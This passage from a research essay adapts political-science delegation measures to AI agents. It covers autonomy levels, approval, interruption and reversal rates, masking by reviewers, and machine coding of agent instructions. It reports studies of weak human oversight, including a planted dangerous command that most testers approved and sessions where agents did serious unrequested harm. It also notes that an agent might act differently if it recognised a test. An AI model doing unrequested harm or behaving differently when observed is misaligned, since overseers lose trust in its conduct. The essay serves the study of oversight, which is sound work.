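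The index counts the power to propose as discretion, and its equal weights take off only a fourteenth for the approval rule. A skeptic could argue that the design agent has no discretion either, since it can't take a step alone, so both agents should score zero and the rankings wouldn't be reversed. But they would still be reversed if the owner let the design agent build and test drafts alone and approved only what goes live. The agent would then make real choices by itself and still be at L4, below the payments agent.

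### Why level numbers should not be averaged

Average autonomy levels can't show which of two companies gives its agents more autonomy if the answer depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one company has agents at L1 and L5, and a second has agents at L3 and L4. The averages are 3.0 and 3.5, so the second company appears to give its agents more autonomy. But the top level, L5, could be numbered 10 without changing the order of the levels. The averages would then be 5.5 and 3.5, and the first company would appear to give its agents more autonomy.

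The steps on a scale may not all measure the same thing. In SAE's driving standard, *J3016* (2018), levels 3 and 4 differ in who takes over when something goes wrong, while levels 4 and 5 differ in where the car can drive. The standard calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal," which makes them labels for categories, and it rules out fractions such as 2.5. An interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) includes the response "There are no in-betweens!" to carmakers' talk of "Level 2-Plus."

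Averaging across attributes is no safer. If lower, middle and higher count as 1, 2 and 3, GPT-Academic averages 2.4 on the five attributes and AutoTx 2.2, which makes two very different applications look alike. It is better to report how many agents are at each level. Anthropic's averages are easier to defend because a ten-point scale has finer steps, but they still assume that the steps are equal. A difference as small as that between 7.7 and 7.6 can't support any conclusion.

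### When to use each

Levels suit rules and product labels better than discretion scores do. The purposes that SAE's *J3016* (2021) lists for its levels include clarifying the driver's role, settling which systems a law covers and giving people a useful shorthand. Buyers of an AI agent likewise need to know whether it will ask before it spends their money, which they can learn from "L4" but not from "0.26". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the user-role levels and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. Legal and risk reviewers at a company can also apply the five levels without learning to code provisions.

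The index would make a poor legal threshold because it is easy to game. If a regulator capped d at 0.20, the shop owner could bring her refund agent down from 0.26 to just under 0.20 by adding six harmless rules about greetings and packaging, without taking away any of its choices. Levels can be abused in a different way, because an agent keeps its L4 label even if its owner approves everything unread.

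An index is more useful for research on many agents at the same level. If 500 shops use one refund product with the same approval settings, all their agents may be at L4, and only a measure of the instructions can show which owners leave more to the agent. An index can also detect small revisions to an agent's instructions, most of which would not change its level. Researchers who record both the score and the level can check whether owners who write looser instructions also supervise less.

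## Using approvals, interruptions and reversals to measure discretion in practice

Instructions and permissions show only how much discretion an agent is meant to have. To measure how much it has in practice, researchers need records of what people do when the agent asks for approval, acts or makes a mistake.

Gastinger and Heldt use the Development Cooperation Instrument, an EU aid program, to illustrate their technique for studying the European Commission's actual discretion. A researcher could do something similar for an AI agent by checking the records to see how each grant and constraint in its instructions worked in practice. Provision 2 of the refund instructions requires approval for claims over $100, so the researcher would look up how many such claims arrived, how long the owner spent on each and how many she refused. Provision 18 requires a weekly summary, which does little to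 limit the agent if the owner never opens it.

### Formal and real authority

An owner can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In its model, an agent recommends a project and the principal can always overrule him. She does so only if she has learned enough about the options to prefer a different one. Otherwise she does best to approve the recommendation, because an option she picked blindly could be worse.

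Let E be the probability that the principal informs herself and e the probability that the agent informs itself. The agent has real authority with probability (1 - E) × e. The shop agent's instructions reserve claims over $100 for the owner. If she looks into one in five of them and the agent understands nine in ten, the agent has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of these claims.

E falls when the principal has too much to supervise or must decide quickly. She may also leave small matters alone on purpose, because in the model an agent who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects. This benefit may not apply to an AI agent, whose effort doesn't obviously depend on getting its way. The model also assumes that an agent who has learned nothing will admit it and recommend doing nothing, whereas an AI agent may recommend a refund anyway.

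### The rates and their denominators

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 claims in a month. Each claim takes one turn, a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the owner.

| Rate | What to count | What to divide by | One month at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Requests the owner refuses | All requests for approval | 3 of 100 (3%) |
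| Interruption rate | Turns the owner stops partway | All turns | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Question rate | Turns in which the agent stops to ask what she wants | All turns | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Reversal rate | Completed actions that a person undoes | All completed actions | 18 of 900 (2%) |

The refusal rate covers only actions the agent must ask about. Suppose 60 of the 100 requests were for less than $200, and the owner refused one of those. If she raised the ceiling to $200, she would receive 40 requests and refuse two, so her refusal rate would rise from 3% to 5% even though she was checking fewer actions. Researchers should therefore publish the share of actions that need approval, here 10%, next to the refusal rate.

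Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the program not to ask again about a shell command. Both choices reduce the number of approval requests, which is the denominator of the approval rate.

Anyone counting reversals should also count, separately, the actions that nobody could undo. The owner can cancel store credit but can't unsend an email, so an agent that mostly sends emails will have few reversals even if the emails are bad.

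### What the records of coding agents show

The most detailed records come from programming. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

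Experienced users appear to give the agent more freedom if discretion is measured only by approvals, but less if it is measured only by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that they may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have been unusual from the start, in which case the figures partly reflect differences between people rather than changes with experience.

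Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than disagreement. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. A researcher who wants to count overrides of the agent's choices should first classify the reasons for the interruptions.

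*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. The developers who share their logs are early adopters, and the two teams may have classified questions differently, so neither ordering is certain to hold for other users.

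Baumann and colleagues found that users mostly disagreed with the agent after it had finished a turn. Users then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission requests. A researcher who counted only refusals would conclude that users hardly ever object to what the agent does.

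Users reject plans, which set out what the agent intends to do before it starts, much more often than commands, at a rate of 39%. A plan contains more choices than a single command, and there are fewer plans to read. Pooling the two kinds of request would hide the difference. If an agent submitted 100 plans and 5,000 commands, and users rejected them at these rates, the combined rejection rate would be 3.7%.

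### The experiment with a planted command

To find out how carefully people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers took part in a coding study in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect.

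Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If repeated requests caused that decline, stricter written rules could leave the agent freer in practice. An owner who adds approval rules lowers her agent's designed discretion, but she may then receive so many requests that she stops reading them.

Anthropic published these August figures as part of its case for making auto mode the default. Auto mode's checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people working on real projects might be more careful, though people whom nobody is evaluating might be less careful. The experiment is good evidence that an approval doesn't prove the user was paying attention, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to any particular user.

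### Why few overrides can mean opposite things

Congress rarely cut government agencies' budgets, revised their mandates or rejected the President's nominees to run them, and scholars once took this as evidence that it didn't control the agencies. As Epstein and O'Halloran recount, Weingast and Moran replied that perfect control would produce the same inactivity. If agencies expect Congress to punish them for stepping out of line, they never do so, and Congress never has to act. This is the problem of *observational equivalence*, in which different explanations predict the same observations.

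A low refusal rate at the refund desk has at least three possible explanations. The agent may follow its instructions perfectly. It may have learned from earlier refusals what the owner dislikes and stopped proposing it. Or the owner may approve whatever the agent proposes.

In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal overrules a share E × (1 - α) of the agent's recommendations, where E is the probability that she informs herself about the options and α is the probability that she and the agent prefer the same one. A low rate of overruling therefore can't separate good behavior from poor oversight, because it can mean either that the two usually agree (high α) or that she rarely checks (low E).

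In the table, two owners each receive 1,000 requests and refuse 3% of them. A bad request is one the owner would refuse if she understood it.

| | Careful owner | Hurried owner |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 30 | 221 |
| Share of bad requests she refuses | 100% | 13.6% |
| Requests refused | 30 | 30 |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | 191 |

The hurried owner's catch rate comes from the tester experiment, where the planted commands were clearly dangerous. People may be better or worse at noticing ordinary mistakes, so we can't conclude that 22% of real requests to Claude Code are bad. With the 5% catch rate from late in the testers' sessions, the same 3% refusal rate would imply that 60% of requests were bad. It is almost impossible to tell from the refusal rate alone which of these figures is closest.

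The table also assumes that the owner never refuses a good request. An owner who refused 3% of requests at random would have the same refusal rate no matter how many were bad.

Trends in refusal rates have the same problem. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Refusals have since fallen from 7% to 3%. The agent may have improved, or users may have become less attentive. Users may also have set the program to stop asking about some commands, which would change the mix of requests they still see.

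Intervention counts are easier to interpret alongside a separate measure of results. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that staff had simply stopped paying attention, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

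### Planted cases and random audits

Planted cases measure the reviewer. The shop owner could ask her bookkeeper to slip false claims into the approval queue, such as a $400 refund on a gift card, and make sure that approving one pays nobody. If the owner refuses a known share of bad requests and never refuses good ones, the share of all requests that are bad is

share bad = refusal rate ÷ catch rate

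A small shop can't plant enough bad requests to measure precisely how many its reviewer catches. If she catches three of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. If she then refuses 3% of the agent's real requests, anywhere from 8% to 60% of them could be bad. Even if she caught 14 of 100 planted requests, the range for her catch rate would still be about 9% to 22%. The planted requests also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and if there are too many of them, she may start reading more carefully than usual.

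Random audits estimate the share of an owner's approvals that were bad. Someone with time to investigate draws approved requests at random and checks each one against the instructions and the order records. A sample of 100 is enough to tell the careful owner from the hurried one, because it would contain no bad approvals for the careful owner and about 20 for the hurried owner (191 of her 970 approvals were bad). If a sample of 100 contains no bad approvals, the true share is probably below 3%.

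The sample of sessions must be random. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these figures don't measure how common such harm is in all sessions. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

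An audit resembles what McCubbins and Schwartz call "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress goes looking for problems. "Fire alarm" oversight takes less work because Congress waits for affected groups to complain. At the refund desk, the alarm would come from customers. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses will probably write to the owner, but one who receives $80 for a $40 plate probably won't. An owner who relied on complaints would therefore miss an agent that refunds too freely, which is the kind of drift the owner has most reason to fear.

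Neither method shows whether the agent is following its instructions or anticipating refusals. To find out, a researcher could run the same claims in a test copy of the shop and tell the agent that the owner will approve everything. If it proposes the same refunds as before, the prospect of refusal probably wasn't limiting it. If it proposes more generous refunds, the owner's checks were limiting it even though she seldom used them. This is weaker evidence than an audit because an agent that recognized the test might behave differently.

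### Reverted and rejected code

Reversals are easier to study in software than in most fields because programmers keep a record of every saved change, called a commit, and can undo one commit with another. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared how often projects undid commits from three coding agents and from people.

| Coding agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
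|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

OpenHands may have a higher reversal rate because it is used in new projects, where people try things out and discard them. A low rate is also ambiguous, because people don't revert mistakes they haven't noticed.

Programmers often repair a bad change instead of reverting it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked pull requests, proposed changes that a project can merge (accept) or reject. Within 30 days of merging an agent's pull request, projects made a possible fix in 22.9% of cases and a verified fix in 4.5%. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Agents therefore look less reliable than people when judged by fixes, although Claude Code looks more reliable than people when judged by reverts. But the studies cover different work, and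 Khosravani and Mockus show that the agents found through commits barely overlap with those found through pull requests.

Agents wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to their own pull requests. An agent that repairs its own work without prompting isn't under closer human control, so a reversal should count as oversight only if a person made or ordered it. The log needs to record who asked for each change as well as who wrote it.

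Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits, and that users deleted about 30% of it. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% survived. They point out that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny, another case of observational equivalence.

Many agent pull requests are rejected for reasons that have little to do with the agent's choices, so rejections don't directly measure how often reviewers refuse those choices. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) reports that projects merged 86.9% of 12,256 agent pull requests, nearly all from OpenAI's Codex. The other 13.1% were not all refusals, since some were still open. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the request, the work was a duplicate, or builds or tests failed. After inspecting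 717 agent pull requests by hand, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concluded that outcomes alone don't separate the agent's failures from the effects of how the project works.

A merge doesn't show that a person approved the work. In projects with both human and agent pull requests, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71.1% of the agents' pull requests had recorded reviews. Of those reviewed requests, 57.6% had only AI reviewers. That leaves about 30% of the agents' pull requests with a recorded human review. The true share may be higher, because people can read a change without leaving a comment.

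Comparable records from other fields seem scarce. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review it before release. The company expects the shift from approving each action to monitoring and intervening to be slower, or to look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Refunds are easy to judge, but a customer may have spent the money before anyone checks, so a low reversal rate for refunds may mean only that mistakes were found too late to undo.

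### How corrections hide the agent's errors

Good oversight can make an agent look more reliable than it is. *Minimal Oversight* calls this *masking* and measures it by comparing how often the agent is right before correction with how often the final output is right. If σ is the agent's own success rate and c is the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and fixes, then

corrected success rate = σ + (1 - σ) × c

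In the paper's example, the agent is right 66.7% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so the final output is right 90% of the time. The masking index is 0.90 ÷ 0.667, or 1.35, so the system appears 35% more competent than the agent alone.

Suppose these figures describe the refund desk. The owner sees in her records that 90% of refunds were correct and decides that the agent no longer needs her. Once she stops checking, 33% of refunds will be wrong instead of 10%. Masking also makes it take longer to notice that an agent is getting worse. If the agent's own success rate fell from 66.7% to 55%, the rate in her records would fall only from 90% to 86.5%.

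In the paper's reconstruction of a software team's workflow, the success rate at the review stage was 62% before correction and 90% after. The refund example also ends at 90%, but with a better agent, so the final figure can't show how much of the quality comes from the agent and how much from the reviewer. The paper tests its theory mainly in simulations that share its assumptions, including that a reviewer's catch rate never changes. The testers' declining attention suggests that this assumption overestimates human reviewers.

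Masking also affects override rates if corrections aren't recorded. An owner who changes a $90 refund to $45 before approving it has overridden the agent, but a log that stores only the final payment will record an approval. The log should keep the agent's original proposal, the final action, and the name of anyone who changed the proposal. A researcher can then estimate the agent's error rate from a random sample of the original proposals, including those the owner approved without reading.

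## Coding instructions by machine

Because hand coding is slow and word counts are crude, political scientists have also tried to automate the coding itself. Some train a classifier on hand-coded provisions, some write rules based on grammar, and some give a language model the codebook and have it apply the definitions.

### Training a classifier on hand-coded laws

Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, estimated the discretion in all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. They started from 158 major laws that Franchino had coded by hand. The article's *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning* sets out the steps:

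1. Split the laws into 8,417 provisions, each labeled for whether it delegates authority and which constraints it contains.
2. Reduce each provision to a list of its words and two-word phrases, without punctuation or common words such as "the." After dropping rare terms, the researchers had 1,278 left.
3. Train a set of decision trees for each label. A tree sorts provisions by the terms they contain. In one tree for delegation to national authorities, the top term is "member state."
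4. Test the trees on provisions held back from training.
5. Apply them to new laws. A provision counts as delegating if its estimated probability is above 50%, and a type of constraint counts as present if at least one provision passes the same mark. The usual formulas then give r, k and d.

*Precision* is the share of flagged provisions that really belong in the category. *Recall* is the share of provisions in the category that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

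F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The delegation classifiers scored 0.75 for the Commission and 0.73 for national authorities. Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure, because most provisions delegate nothing and few contain any given constraint. A simpler method that Anastasopoulos and Bertelli tried for comparison was 98.4% accurate but found fewer than 5% of the Commission's duties to consult.

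The constraint classifiers were much less reliable. Franchino and colleagues reassessed all 16, treating an F1 score above 0.5 as acceptable. Five did well, three were middling at best and eight did poorly.

One cause is that different constraints can have similar wording, such as a rule that another body *must* approve a decision and a rule that it *may* step in. A list of words also doesn't record who does what. For example, two articles in a 1962 regulation share most of their words, but one requires the Commission to consult a member state's authorities before deciding, and the other requires member states to consult the Commission before acting.

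The opposite problem arises when one type of constraint has many wordings. The wording of rulemaking requirements depends on the policy, so a rule about nurses' training hours may share almost no terms with one about transport documents. Some types are also very rare. For national authorities, the training data contained only 33 spending limits and 19 requirements for approval by another executive body. Rarity matters less if legislators always use the same phrases, as they do for public hearings. The classifier for public hearings had only 22 examples for training and testing combined, but it found every hearing requirement in the test, and about seven in ten of the provisions it flagged were hearing requirements.

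Step 5 creates a further difficulty for k, because a single false alarm adds a type. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 200 of the provisions that lack a given type of constraint. The chance of at least one false alarm for that type is about 10% in a text with 20 provisions and about 94% in the banking directive, which has 551. Long texts would therefore appear to contain nearly every type on the list.

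### Using grammar to find who may do what

In *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020) wrote rules based on sentence structure and applied them to a century of US state laws. A program called a dependency parser first labels each sentence's subject, verb, auxiliary verb and any negation. The rules then match those labels against patterns. The table gives the main pattern for each category.

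| Category | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | "Shall," "must" or "will" with an active verb | The Governor shall act |
| Constraint | An auxiliary such as "shall" or "may" with "not" | The Governor shall not act |
| Permission | "May" or "can" with an ordinary verb | The Governor may act |
| Entitlement | "Shall," "must" or "will" with a passive verb | The Governor shall be considered |

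Other patterns cover verbs such as "require," "prohibit" and "allow." The parser identifies the subject of each sentence, so researchers can count only the sentences in which the governor is the one who acts.

Vannoni and colleagues count "The Governor shall act" as delegation because it gives the governor a job, but it may leave the governor no choice about how to do it. Under the coding rule for AI agents, a permission is usually closer to a grant of discretion than their delegation category is.

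The researchers tested the rules by comparing the machine's counts with Franchino's hand coding of EU laws. The counts explained 44% of the variation in delegations (R² = 0.44) but only 6% of the variation in constraints. The researchers suggest that the hand coding of constraints may itself be subjective. In a separate sample that they coded blind, the parser's coding matched the human coding on over 80% of delegations.

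Franchino and colleagues built a more elaborate version that also recognizes institutions and kinds of verb. It treats "the Commission shall inform the Member States" as a constraint because "inform" describes a reporting duty, but treats "shall" with a general verb such as "apply" as a grant of power. They compared its constraint counts, and those of the trained classifiers, with hand coding of 276 laws from 1985 to 2016.

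| Constraints on | Grammar-based counts | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| The Commission | 0.47 | 0.30 |

These figures are correlations with the hand-coded counts. The grammar rules did better for both, but even a correlation of 0.64 means the machine's counts explain only about 41% of the variation. The comparison also puts the classifiers at some disadvantage, because they were trained on laws passed between 1958 and 1993. The grammar rules overcounted constraints, probably because human coders count "member states shall" as a constraint only when detailed rules follow.

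The method has since improved. In *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts*, Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026) ran grammar-based extraction rules on more than 600,000 sentences from 9,319 EU laws. They report that the rules performed very well when checked against human annotation and outperformed transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. This result supports using such rules for EU law, where drafters keep to a small set of standard phrases.

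### Giving a language model the codebook

The third method needs no training data, though examples help. A researcher writes a prompt containing the definition of a grant, some borderline cases and the provision, then asks a language model to label the provision. *Measuring Delegation and Discretion in Democratic Political Institutions with Artificial Intelligence* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2024), an unfinished draft, includes such a prompt. The prompt defines delegation as a major provision that lets another government body move policy away from the status quo. It lists ten things that count as delegation, such as the right to issue waivers, and six that don't, such as a duty to report.

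In their tests on EU provisions, GPT-4o labeled 84% correctly, but its precision was 0.29, so about seven in ten of the delegations it reported were false. The draft gives GPT-4o's F1 as 0.91. At that precision, the F1 for delegating provisions can't exceed 0.45, so the 0.91 must largely reflect the many provisions that delegate nothing. The later article, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025) in *Delegation Across Democracies*, concludes that smaller models trained on legal text and then on coded examples can identify delegation with high accuracy.

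GPT-4o is now old, and other studies of language models report better results. *PolicyKG* (2026) had a model sort 443 rules from institutional policies into obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The model was right 86.9% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71. On a separate sample of 50 sentences, its kappa against the majority human label was 0.63, compared with 0.84 among three people.

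The errors would matter a great deal for a discretion score, because the model did poorly on permissions. It labeled 49 of the 75 correctly and 22 of the others as obligations. Its published F1 implies that it labeled only 50 rules as permissions. If each permission counted as a grant, r would be 0.11 instead of 0.17, a third too low, despite the model's high overall accuracy.

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) found, by contrast, that models correctly labeled every legal term they extracted as an obligation, permission or prohibition. They had more trouble finding the terms, and even the setup with the best recall missed about 16% of them. The difference from *PolicyKG* may come from the texts, so a good result on one kind of document does not guarantee a good result on another.

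Small tests can also overstate a model's accuracy. *Introduction to the Nondelegation Project (Beta), Version 1.0* (McLaughlin and Scacchi, 2025), a working paper from the advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation, compared five models that sorted statutes into general and specific delegations. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 94%, but the test had only 18 statutes. A model that gets 17 of 18 right could have a true accuracy from about 74% to 99%.

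### One line of the refund instructions

Provision 4 of the refund agent's instructions reads, "If a return is late, use your judgment: pay in full, pay part or refuse." A human coder immediately recognizes this as a grant of discretion. The three methods handle it differently.

A trained classifier would reduce the line to terms such as "return," "late," "judgment," "pay" and "refuse." None of these resembles "member state" or the other terms that indicate delegation in EU law, so a classifier trained on EU laws would probably label the line as granting no authority. Training on refund instructions should help, but people would have to code many of them first.

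In provision 4, a parser would identify "use" as the main verb and "judgment" as its object. It would find no "shall" or "may," and no subject, because commands leave out "you." None of the rules in Vannoni and colleagues' table matches, so the provision would not be counted. Vannoni and colleagues warn that their legal rules would not work well on other kinds of language. In the whole text, the permission rule would match only provisions 1, 9 and 11, which contain "may." The constraint rules would match nothing, since "Never refund a gift card" has no auxiliary verb. The machine coding would therefore give r = 0.15, k = 0 and d = 0.15, compared with 0.40, 0.36 and 0.26 by hand.

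Researchers could fix some of these problems by treating a command without a subject as addressed to the agent, "never" as a prohibition, and phrases such as "use your judgment" and "choose" as grants of discretion. "Sort out delivery problems with the courier" would still be hard to code, because it gives the agent a choice without any word that signals one.

A current language model would very probably code provision 4 correctly, since the codebook can include a rule that a grant doesn't have to contain the word "may." The model should receive the whole text, because another provision might already settle the decision. It should also quote the words that grant the choice, so a person can check them.

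Real configuration files present the same difficulties on a large scale. Zarzycki found that plain commands without words such as "must" are the most common form of instruction. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) suggests that models may not recognize these as obligations. In one set of sentences about moral duties, GPT-4o classified 6% as expressing an obligation without such words and 99% with them. Those sentences were not commands, and newer models may do better, but a validation sample should include many instructions without "must."

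Code blocks are also hard to classify, because a list of commands may be background or an instruction to run exactly those commands. Zarzycki often read such lists as rules where the models labeled them references. Permission settings in a structured format are easier to classify, because an ordinary program can read the allow and deny lists exactly.

### How well models code configuration files

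Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had GPT-5 assign topics to the 332 files they had coded by hand. It did best on concrete instructions about building and implementing software. For configuration and environment, it found 91% of the files that covered the topic, but only 64% of its flags were correct. These rates imply that it flagged about 183 files, when 129 covered the topic.

Coding instructions by machine has become cheap. In Zarzycki's project, extracting and coding 341,852 statements cost about $196, less than a tenth of a cent each. Claude Haiku, a small model, did most of the coding, and the larger Claude Sonnet coded a sample. Depending on the question, agreement (kappa) was 0.76 to 0.89 between Sonnet and the still larger Opus, but 0.47 to 0.81 between Haiku and Sonnet. The models agreed less with Zarzycki's own blind coding. On whether a statement was a description, a reference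 or a rule, kappa was only 0.33 to 0.40. He coded just 60 statements, though, and a second person might have disagreed with him too.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used a language model to extract explicit instructions from 621 versions of configuration files, then had a model write a small program to check whether agents' code followed each one. They accepted a program only if it passed enough tests and at least one independently written program supported it. Researchers coding discretion could take a similar precaution by running the codebook prompt several times and sending any provision with conflicting answers to a person. Repeated runs will not catch mistakes that the model makes every time.

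None of these studies tested how accurately a model identifies where instructions give an AI agent a choice. Even so, a language model is the best starting point for such texts, because the alternatives depend on legal phrasing or on training data that does not yet exist.

### Checking the machine and correcting the total

A researcher with 10,000 refund instructions could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of complete texts, and have two people code them before they see the machine's answers.
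2. Use half of the sample to improve the prompt, then freeze the prompt and measure its errors on the other half.
3. Report precision and recall separately for grants and for each type of constraint, adding extra texts for rare types.
4. Use the measured error rates to correct the total.

Zarzycki followed the second and fourth steps when he applied Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' topics to his own files. The correction requires two error rates. *Sensitivity* (Se) is another name for recall. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of provisions outside the category that the machine correctly leaves out. If q is the share of provisions the machine flags, the estimated true share is

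p = (q + Sp - 1) ÷ (Se + Sp - 1)

Suppose the machine flags 29% of provisions as grants, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Then the corrected share of grants is p = (0.29 + 0.95 - 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.75, or 0.32. For example, if 320 of 1,000 provisions are grants, the machine correctly flags 256 of them and wrongly flags 34 of the other 680, for a total of 290. The raw share is too low because the 64 grants it misses outnumber the 34 provisions it wrongly flags.

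The same error rates would make machine coding unreliable for a rare constraint. If only 10 of 1,000 provisions contained a spending limit, the machine would find eight of them and wrongly flag about 50 others, so only about 14% of the provisions it flagged would contain one.

The corrected share is only as reliable as the error rates estimated from the hand-coded sample. If the 0.80 came from a sample with 64 grants, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 0.69 to 0.88. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected share between 0.29 and 0.38. The formula corrects the average for a group but can't identify which provisions the machine got wrong, so one shop's score may still be badly off. It also assumes the error rates are the same throughout the group. If jewelers tend to write "you may" and clothes shops tend to write "use your judgment," a machine that relies on "may" needs a separate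 correction for each.

### When the coder changes or shares the agent's habits

Replacing the coding model can create a false trend. Suppose 32% of provisions are grants in both 2026 and 2027. The first year's model, with the error rates above, would report 29%, while a new model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 would report 37%. Researchers should have the new model recode the old texts, or measure its errors on a fresh hand-coded sample and correct both years' figures. Keeping the old model isn't always possible, and its error rates may change anyway as people write instructions differently.

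A coder may overlook discretion if it runs on the same model as the refund agent, or a closely related one. Suppose both read "sort out delivery problems with the courier" as an instruction to ask the courier for a refund. The coder would mark the provision as leaving no choice, and the agent would never consider sending a replacement, even though the owner had left that decision to the agent.

Agreement between models would not reveal this. Zarzycki's three models all came from Anthropic, and they agreed with one another much more than with him. Using a model from another company as a coder may help, but models from different companies share some biases. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, all six models, from four developers, were far more likely to label everyday sentences as obligations when the sentences contained words such as "must." The hand coders should therefore list the outcomes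 that each provision allows, including those the agent never chooses, before they see any model's answer.

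## Testing whether a score measures discretion

A machine that codes instructions exactly as people would still produces a poor score if the codebook measures the wrong thing. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what researchers use it to measure, and they usually test it by asking three questions:

- Coverage: does the score take in everything that belongs to the concept?
- Agreement: does it rank cases in much the same way as other measures of the same thing?
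- Prediction: does it rise and fall when theory says that discretion should?

### Does the score cover the concept?

Epstein and O'Halloran found no delegation in 25 of their 257 laws, so about 90% of major laws delegate something. Clouser McCann and Shipan (2022), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, put the share above 99% for major laws from 1947 to 2016.

The longer period explains little of the gap, because the researchers disagree about the same laws. A comparison of their published lists shows that Clouser McCann and Shipan found delegation in at least 22 of the 25 laws that scored zero.

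Part of the explanation is that Clouser McCann and Shipan used a database of agencies' regulatory activity and searched the full text of laws for words such as "secretary," "board" and "commission," instead of relying on summaries. According to the *Online Appendices* to their article, the Internal Revenue Code of 1954 lets the Treasury Secretary authorize banks to collect taxes under conditions he sets. A summary of the whole tax code could easily leave out that provision.

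Clouser McCann and Shipan ask whether a law delegates any authority at all, while Epstein and O'Halloran count only major grants of discretion. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which Congress passed in 1970, set the exact wording of the warning on cigarette packages and banned broadcast advertising from a fixed date. Epstein and O'Halloran scored the act zero. But it allowed the Federal Trade Commission to make rules on tobacco advertising after July 1971, and it left the Justice Department to decide whether a warning was "conspicuous" enough to avoid a court case.

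Two measures sometimes count the same clause in opposite directions. The 1955 law that raised the minimum wage lets people challenge the Labor Secretary's orders in court. Clouser McCann and Shipan treat this as a sign of delegation, since nobody would need to appeal if the Secretary had nothing to decide. But Epstein and O'Halloran's checklist counts an appeals procedure as a constraint.

Both findings can therefore be right. Three of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 delegated substantive authority, so it counts as a delegating law under either definition, but its delegation ratio is 0.02. A yes-or-no measure can't rank laws if almost every law gets the same score. It does show that a score of zero means only that coders found no major grant of authority in a summary.

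Some of the zeros are harder to defend. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, examined a 1968 tax and spending law that scored zero even though it gave the budget director substantial power. The law capped the number of federal civilian employees and let the director move vacancies from one agency to another when he thought it necessary.

Comparing datasets can introduce new errors. The appendices list the one-sentence draft amendment and the 1961 appropriation for Latin America as laws in which Epstein and O'Halloran found no delegation, but their article gives both laws the top score of 1.00.

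Clouser McCann and Shipan also found that the number of agencies receiving authority in each law has grown. The discretion index doesn't measure this growth, because it counts a provision once whether it empowers one agency or six.

### Control that the text leaves out

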